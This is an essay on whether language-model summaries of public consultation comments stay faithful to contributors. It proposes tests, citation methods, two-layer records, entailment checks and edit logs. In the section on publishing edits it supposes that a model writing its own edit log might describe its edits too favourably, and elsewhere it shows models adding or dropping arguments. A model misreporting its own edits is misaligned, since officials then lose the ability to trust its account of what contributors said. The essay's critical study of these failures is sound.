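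### "That's what I meant all along"

A defender of approval could answer that people often don't know how to say what they mean. Suppose someone spends ten minutes explaining what is wrong with a meeting, then says "yes, exactly" when a colleague says "you feel they'd already decided". The colleague has added words the speaker didn't have, but it would be strange to call this persuasion. One of Yun and colleagues' participants discovered she had misread the questionnaire, and her revised answers were presumably more accurate.

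Klingefjord and colleagues make a stronger claim in the theory behind the moral graph. Drawing on the philosophers Charles Taylor and Ruth Chang, they argue that a person becomes wiser by moving to a new value that clarifies what was important about the old one, or balances it with other things they care about. Edelman and colleagues add that such changes can be judged from the valuer's own perspective, for example by asking whether the new value corrects an error or omission in the old one. If the bike-lane contributor cared about fairness all along but had never found the word for it, the steelman would be more faithful to them than their own comment.

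This is possible, but it is easy to write a convincing story about somebody coming to understand themselves better. In one of the stories for the moral graph, a parent who wanted to instil discipline realises that they were after a sense of achievement, and that curiosity is a better route to it. A parent who began with curiosity could just as easily realise that their child never finishes anything, and that discipline was the point. Both stories sound like growing wiser, so that impression doesn't show that either parent has. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that a convincing story could sway participants and that GPT-4's own biases could shape the stories.

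Taylor's view also makes it harder to say that a person meant the improved version all along. He thought that putting a vague sense of what matters into words partly shapes it. The contributor who hears "fair spending" and says "yes, exactly" may have had only a vague sense that could have become a concern for fairness, a wish to be left alone or resentment. There might be no fact about which of these they meant before somebody suggested one.

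Contributors have a right to change their minds. If they hear the steelman, think about it and want the city to have it, the city should accept it as their view, just as it would accept a letter that a lawyer drafted and they signed. Their approval makes them responsible for the new statement, but it doesn't make that statement a summary of their original comment. If the city filed the steelman under the original comment's date, it would mislead an official who wanted to know what residents were angry about before anyone discussed it with them.

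### Telling recognition from persuasion

Researchers could learn more by asking about cases where the plain and improved versions lead to different answers. One is the protected lane to the bus station for poorer, long-standing residents, because the steelman implies support for it and the original comment doesn't. Researchers could ask half of a group of contributors whether they support that lane before they read their improved summaries, and ask the other half afterwards. If the summaries only put existing views into better words, the two halves should answer similarly. If support is much higher in the half asked afterwards, the summaries have probably changed what people want.

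Several recent studies compare a model's account of someone with that person's own answers instead of relying on their approval. *Beyond Value Elicitation* (2025) had people play a role-playing game about privacy, then tested whether a model given the game records could predict how they answered ten yes-or-no questions a few days later. *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You* (2026) interviewed 46 people and used their answers to 25 everyday dilemmas as the standard. This is a stricter test than approval, but a faithful summary can fail it. If the bike-lane contributor writes one thing and chooses another, a faithful summary of what they wrote will predict their choices badly.

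Researchers could also show contributors a plain summary and an improved one, unlabeled and in random order. They should ask which is closer to what the contributor wrote and, separately, which the contributor would like the city to read. Someone who picks the plain summary for the first question and the improved one for the second has made clear that they welcome the improvement but that it isn't what they wrote.

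Another test would show each contributor one of two improved versions of their comment, chosen at random. For the bike-lane comment, one version could say that the contributor mainly objects to who benefits, and would welcome lanes for poorer residents. The other could say that they mainly object to the city steering how people travel, and would oppose lanes anywhere. If 80% of each group said "that's what I meant", at least 60% of contributors would probably have accepted whichever version they were shown (80% + 80% − 100%), even though the two versions can't both be what they had meant.

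Finally, researchers could show some contributors a plain summary and others an improved one, wait a few weeks, and then ask them all to explain their view again in their own words, without showing them any summary. *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026) uses a similar design. Participants judged moral dilemmas alone, discussed dilemmas a week later with one of two models that had different moral outlooks, and judged them alone again two weeks after that. Researchers would need to compare the two groups because a contributor who has been persuaded may stay persuaded, as the people in Strandberg's experiments did for at least a week.

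| Test | If people recognise their own view | If the summary persuades them |
|---|---|---|
| Ask about the bus-station lane before or after the improved summary | Similar answers | More support afterwards |
| Ask which version is closer to what they wrote | Many choose the improved one | Many choose the plain one, or can't tell |
| Show people one of two conflicting improvements | Most accept one and reject the other | Most accept whichever they see |
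| Ask again weeks later, with no summary | The improved reason turns up in both groups | It turns up mainly in the group that read it |

The last row needs some caution because someone who has finally found the right words will probably keep using them. The improved reason could therefore be more common in the group that read it even if nobody changed their mind. Asking both groups about the bus-station lane at the same time would help, because a difference in their answers would suggest that reading the improved reason had changed people's views and not just their wording.

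A council couldn't do all this for every contributor, and many wouldn't reply. In the study of moral dilemmas, 34 of 160 paid participants didn't complete all three rounds. But a council could try it with a few hundred volunteers before using a model on fifty thousand responses. It would then know roughly how often people approve of that model's improvements, and so how strongly their approval suggests that a summary is faithful.

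## How can a summary keep what was said apart from what was added?

A council that can't ask fifty thousand people whether it has understood them can still show officials which parts of a summary came from contributors and which the summariser added. Engineers developed many of the methods for doing this to catch claims that a model had made up, so these methods need some adapting to catch contributors' claims that a model has improved.

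### Linking each claim to the original words

Talk to the City, an open-source tool from the AI Objectives Institute, uses a language model to extract people's claims from free-text answers or interview transcripts and sort them into topics. Readers of the report can open a claim to see the quotations behind it.

The AI Objectives Institute tried the tool on interviews with 12 people in Michigan, ten of whom had been in prison. The participants reviewed the report and flagged claims they thought were wrong, according to the institute's *Using AI to Give People a Voice*. The model had extracted 529 claims. About 26 were inaccurate, in the wrong category or bad enough to remove, and the team removed 15, according to the institute's *Process Card* (2024).

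An error rate of 5% is low, but the developers measured it themselves on one small project. It also covers only the claims that the model extracted, so it can't show how much the model left out.

One problem was the model's use of the word "convict", which went against the community's norms. A quotation about someone's years in prison would support a claim that called them a convict, so a reader who checked only for accuracy might accept the claim. But the quotation at least lets the reader see whether the word came from the speaker or the model.

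Sensemaker, a toolkit from Google's Jigsaw unit, combines people's statements with their votes on one another's statements. Jigsaw has used it for a large public conversation in Bowling Green, Kentucky. According to Jigsaw's *Sensemaking Tools Documentation*, the passages on common ground and differences of opinion have citations that readers can hover over to see the original statement and its votes. The overview, which busy readers are most likely to read, is a summary of other summaries.

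The passages with citations exclude any statement that received fewer than 20 votes. This prevents two votes from looking like broad support, but it also excludes statements that few people saw, however well they express somebody's values. Jigsaw has checked the tool's output for invented content, by hand and with models, but the documentation gives no error rates. According to the documentation, comments end up in the same topics about 90% of the time when the tool runs again, which shows that the sorting is consistent but not that it is correct.

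Links can also be wrong. In *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023) had people check the citations in four AI search engines. The citations fully supported only about half of the generated sentences. Those products are old now, but this kind of error isn't specific to them. *WebCiteS* (2024), which tested summaries of Chinese web search results, found that a model can write something its sources support and still cite the wrong source.

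Long sentences make this worse. Suppose a summary reads, "The contributor says that nobody uses the bike lanes and that the money should go to poorer residents." A link from the whole sentence to the comment looks fine because the comment does contain the first half. *Verifiable Generation with Subsentence-Level Fine-Grained Citations* (2024) proposes citations for parts of sentences. The words about poorer residents would then need their own link, and the summariser would find nothing to link them to.

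Linking each claim in a summary to its source can't show what the summary left out. *Evaluating LLM-Driven Summarisation of Parliamentary Debates with Computational Argumentation* (2026) maps the arguments for and against each policy in a debate, then calculates how acceptable the policy looks. For one policy, the score was 0.89 based on a summary by the model Haiku, which suggests a near consensus, and 0.54 based on a summary by Sonnet, which suggests a balanced dispute. Haiku had kept three supporting arguments and reduced the whole opposition to one argument, and all four could have had perfect citations. The researchers chose this policy because its scores varied most, so the typical distortion was smaller.

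### A record and a reconstruction

A summariser who wants to help a contributor make their argument can write the summary in two parts. The first closely records the comment, and the second reconstructs the argument under the summariser's name.

The record of the bike-lane comment could read:

> This person opposes any more bike lanes, says that nobody uses them and that they're for "the new people with money", and is "sick of being told how to live".

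The reconstruction could look like this:

| Summariser's reconstruction | Where each step comes from |
|---|---|
| 1. Hardly anybody uses the bike lanes. | Stated, reading "nobody" loosely |
| 2. If hardly anybody uses them, the city should stop adding them. | **Inferred**, to connect step 1 with the demand |
| 3. The lanes are for wealthy newcomers. | Stated |
| 4. If the lanes are for wealthy newcomers, the city should stop adding them. | **Inferred.** The contributor may find this unfair, or may just dislike newcomers |
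| 5. By adding lanes, the city is telling people how to live. | **Inferred.** The comment doesn't name who is doing the telling |
| 6. If adding lanes means telling people how to live, the city should stop. | **Inferred**, to connect step 5 with the demand |
| So the city should stop putting in bike lanes. | Stated |

The summariser added four of the six premises, even though the comment has few gaps that would stop a reader from following it. Most readers would supply the missing premises without noticing.

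 They are also deliberately dull. None of them mentions poorer residents, because the argument holds together without them.

An official who rejects step 2 can see that they are disagreeing with the summariser, and that the contributor might never have relied on that step. But two summarisers may not infer the same things. For the bachelor's thesis *Extracting Value, Value Tension, and Points of Agreement From Deliberation* (Singh, 2026), two people separately marked the values, conflicts between values and points of agreement in five British parliamentary debates. They had 18 items in common, but one marked another 14 and the other another 20. After talking it over, they kept 17 of the shared items and only about half of the rest.

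This is a small study, but it suggests an easy precaution. Two summarisers can write the second layer separately, and the official can give more weight to the steps that both found. Summaries written by models need the same precaution, since the small model Singh used to develop the instructions kept listing values with no basis in the debates.

### Telling a model to leave a bad argument alone

In *Argument Reconstruction as Supervision for Critical Thinking in LLMs*, Ryu, Chu and colleagues (2026) present a system that turns a passage into a list of premises and a conclusion. A model first looks for fallacies, then drafts the list and translates it into formal logic so that a program can test whether the conclusion follows. The program also removes premises the proof doesn't need. A model translates the rest back into English, and a model judges whether the result is faithful. If it isn't,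 the process starts again with the judge's comments.

In one of the paper's examples, the original argument is that we should allow abortion because we allow contraception, and both prevent the development of a potential human being. The first draft contained a rule about *anything* that prevents such development. The judge objected that this would also cover abstinence, so the second draft mentioned only contraception and abortion. For the same reason, the inferred steps for the bike-lane comment are about bike lanes, not public spending in general.

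To compare methods, Ryu and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 read pairs of reconstructions and choose the more faithful one. They instructed it not to reward a version for "fixing" or "improving" the original's logic. If the original has a gap, a faithful version should keep it, and a premise that repairs a fallacy counts as a fault.

| Method | How often the conclusion follows | How often the judge preferred it to the full system |
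|---|---|---|
| Full system | 100% | – |
| Full system without the faithfulness check | 100% | 25.3% |
| An earlier system, designed for sound deductive arguments | 100% | 21.4% |
| GPT-5.2, simply asked for a reconstruction | 80.8% | 48.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, simply asked for a reconstruction | 60.8% | 48.0% |

The last column leaves out ties, so 50% would mean the two methods were equally faithful. The full system was therefore barely more faithful than a strong model on its own. The system's own check mattered much more, and so did permission to leave a fallacy in place. The judge preferred the full system to a version without that permission 74% of the time on arguments with formal fallacies, but only 56% of the time on arguments without fallacies.

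The table also shows that a reconstruction can be logical but unfaithful. Ryu and colleagues found the same after training a small model on their system's reconstructions. The trained model's conclusions followed from its premises 95% of the time, compared with 26% for an ordinary model of the same size, but the judge found the ordinary model more faithful in 64% of comparisons.

The same model ran the system and judged it, which could have favoured the system, though a human expert agreed with about 89% of a sample of its judgements. The passages came from debating handbooks, newspaper columns and other models. They averaged 269 words, while the bike-lane comment has 24. Even in these longer passages, about 41% of the premises in the reconstructions were unstated.

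These instructions would need two changes before being used in a consultation. The judge inside the system, unlike the one used for the comparison, is told to "prefer the strongest sensible reading of ambiguous passages", which invites steelmanning. The system also removes rhetoric, so it might well drop "I'm sick of being told how to live". It can therefore produce the second layer but not the first.

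### Checking in both directions

One text entails another if a reader who accepts the first would have to accept the second. Software can estimate this, and researchers have used these estimates to keep rewritten text close to its original. *ENTRUST* (Chakrabarty, Hidey and Muresan, 2021) aimed to make arguments sound more trustworthy without changing their claims. The system wrote several versions of each argument and kept the one with the best entailment score. In one case, it changed "soft power" to "diplomatic communication" with this check, but to "military strength" without it. People rated how well the rewrites kept the original meaning at 3.3 out of 5 with the check and 3.0 without it.

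A summariser can run such a check in both directions, after splitting the comment and the summary into separate claims:

- support = claims in the summary that the comment entails ÷ all claims in the summary
- retention = claims in the comment that the summary entails ÷ all claims in the comment

The bike-lane comment has four claims: the city should stop putting in lanes, nobody uses them, they are for wealthy newcomers, and the contributor is sick of being told how to live. Checking some summaries by hand gives these results:

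| Summary | Support | Retention |
|---|---|---|
| The close record | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| "Opposes any more bike lanes." | 1 of 1 | 1 of 4 |
| The close record, plus "wants the money spent on poorer residents" | 4 of 5 | 4 of 4 |
| The close record, but with "would prefer not to be told how to live" | 4 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| "Transport money should first serve poorer long-standing residents, and the city should decide with them how to spend it." | 0 of 2 | 0 of 4 |

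The second summary would get full marks on a check for support alone, and the third would get full marks on a check for retention alone. The steelman fails both checks completely.

The fourth summary fails only if whoever split up the comment treated "sick of" as part of the claim. If they recorded the claim as "dislikes being told how to live", the softened version would pass. Chakrabarty and colleagues chose entailment partly because it allows this kind of change. For example, their system changed a "dire moment" for free speech to a "crucial moment", which is less frightening.

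A strict check can also reject a fair reading. "Few people use them" doesn't entail that nobody does, so the charitable summary would lose a point for retention. The summariser should look at which claims fail, not just the score. Splitting a text into claims can also lose the word "because", so the summariser has to list "this is their reason for that" as a separate claim.

### Do a few sentences stand for everyone?

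Retention doesn't work when one summary covers thousands of comments, because a six-sentence summary can't entail them all. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* instead scores how well a summary captures each person's opinion, along with its informativeness, neutrality and suitability for policymakers. None of these scores directly measures whether the summary contains a reason nobody gave.

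De, Gelauff and colleagues (2025), in *Question the Questions*, searched for overlooked groups. In many citizens' assemblies and similar events, participants propose questions for a panel of experts, who have time to answer only a few. With *n* participants and time for *k* questions, a group of *n*/*k* people who want the same thing seems to deserve one of those questions. For 200 participants and ten questions, that is a group of 20.

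A group counts as overlooked if some proposed question suits every member of it better than any of the chosen questions suits any member. The score is:

- score = *k* × (size of the largest overlooked group) ÷ *n*

If the largest overlooked group has nine people, the score is 10 × 9 ÷ 200, or 0.45. Lower scores are better, and a score below 1 means that no group large enough to deserve a question was overlooked.

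De and colleagues did not ask participants how much they liked each question, but estimated it from how close the question's embedding was to that of the participant's own question. They applied the audit to past events on democratic reform and generative AI. They compared the questions moderators had chosen with the most representative set of participants' own questions, as picked by a program, and with new questions written by a language model. Both alternatives generally represented participants better than the moderators' choices did.

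The program's success is unsurprising because it searched for the set with the best score. The model's success is more interesting, but neither consistently beat the other. De and colleagues also point out that participants may more easily trust questions that one of them wrote.

A council could audit a summary in the same way by treating the summary's sentences as the chosen questions. The audit would reveal a sizeable group that the summary left out. It would be worse at finding a group whose view the summary changed, because embeddings can miss a change of position.

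### Publishing the edits

In 2023, Anthropic and a non-profit called the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for an AI model. Their project, Collective Constitutional AI, gathered 1,127 statements and 38,252 votes. The organisers turned the statements with broad support into a list of principles and trained a model on it.

The organisers published the principles and described how they had derived them from participants' statements. Moderators screened out some statements, including hateful ones. The organisers then combined similar statements so that an idea wouldn't get extra weight in training just because many people had repeated it. They also reworded the remaining statements, because participants mostly wrote that an AI should or shouldn't do something, but the training method needed instructions for choosing between two responses.

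That last change can alter a value by turning an absolute prohibition into a preference. Suppose a contributor wrote, "AI should never give medical advice." As an instruction for choosing between responses, this might become "Choose the response that gives less medical advice." If both responses give some, the model will break the contributor's rule even though it follows the instruction.

A general description of the editing lets readers look for problems like this, but it doesn't tell a contributor what happened to their own statement. For that, the summariser has to keep a log with an entry for each one. An entry for the bike-lane comment might read:

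> This comment was merged with 312 others as "Few people use the bike lanes". The summary changed "nobody" to "few people" and left out the complaints that the lanes are for wealthy newcomers and that the commenter is sick of being told how to live.

With such a log, an official could search for everything the summariser left out and find that, say, 200 of the 313 comments complained about newcomers. The log would miss any change the summariser made without noticing. If a model writes the log, ordinary software should also compare the two texts, because the model might describe its edits too favourably.

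### Hostile comments

A close record is hardest to defend when the comment is abusive. The contributor who called the future residents of a hostel "scum" gave the council information it needs. But if the council prints the insult in a public report, the people it insults may read it under the council's logo, and other residents may conclude that this is an acceptable way to talk to the council.

The summariser can usually describe the hostility without repeating all of it. "Opposes the hostel, insults people with addictions and doesn't want them near the contributor's children" keeps the target, the contempt and the demand. The note "offensive language removed" would keep none of these, and readers might imagine anything from swearing at the council to a threat. The official who decides about the hostel should be able to see the exact words, while the public report can use the description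 and mark where it replaces a quotation.

This works only if the summariser describes both sides' hostility in equally plain terms. If one side "insults" people and the other "expresses frustration", the official will get the wrong idea of who is angry with whom.

Comments that are merely ignorant need less protection. CLOSUP, a policy centre at the University of Michigan, organised public comments for the citizens redrawing the state's electoral districts and didn't filter out uninformed ones. "There's no competency test for voting," said Plaut, who worked on the project. He argued that imprecise comments become informative when enough people say similar things. That is a good reason to count them, but it doesn't help when a view appears in only one imprecise comment.

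### Will anyone read it?

A detailed record of every comment, with a reconstruction, links and a log of edits, is cheap to produce. In 2024, the AI Objectives Institute put the cost of Talk to the City at under $10 for about a hundred paragraph-long answers. But the record could easily be longer than the original comments, and an official who ignores the comments will probably ignore the links too.

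Nobody has to read them all, though. If 5% of a model's summaries contain a serious change, someone who compares 60 randomly chosen summaries with their originals has about a 95% chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.95). One person could do that in an afternoon, before the official relies on the other fifty thousand.

The objection that close records favour people who write well is harder to answer. The summariser can reduce the disadvantage to others by correcting everybody's spelling and grammar without changing their claims. The second layer can reduce it a little further by showing how a contributor's complaints might support the demand.

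Officials are most likely to quote the second layer because it is tidier. When somebody pastes a sentence from it into a briefing, the column marked "inferred" is left out. So the summariser should put the warning in the sentence itself: "The contributor may think that the city shouldn't build things few people use, but the comment doesn't say so."
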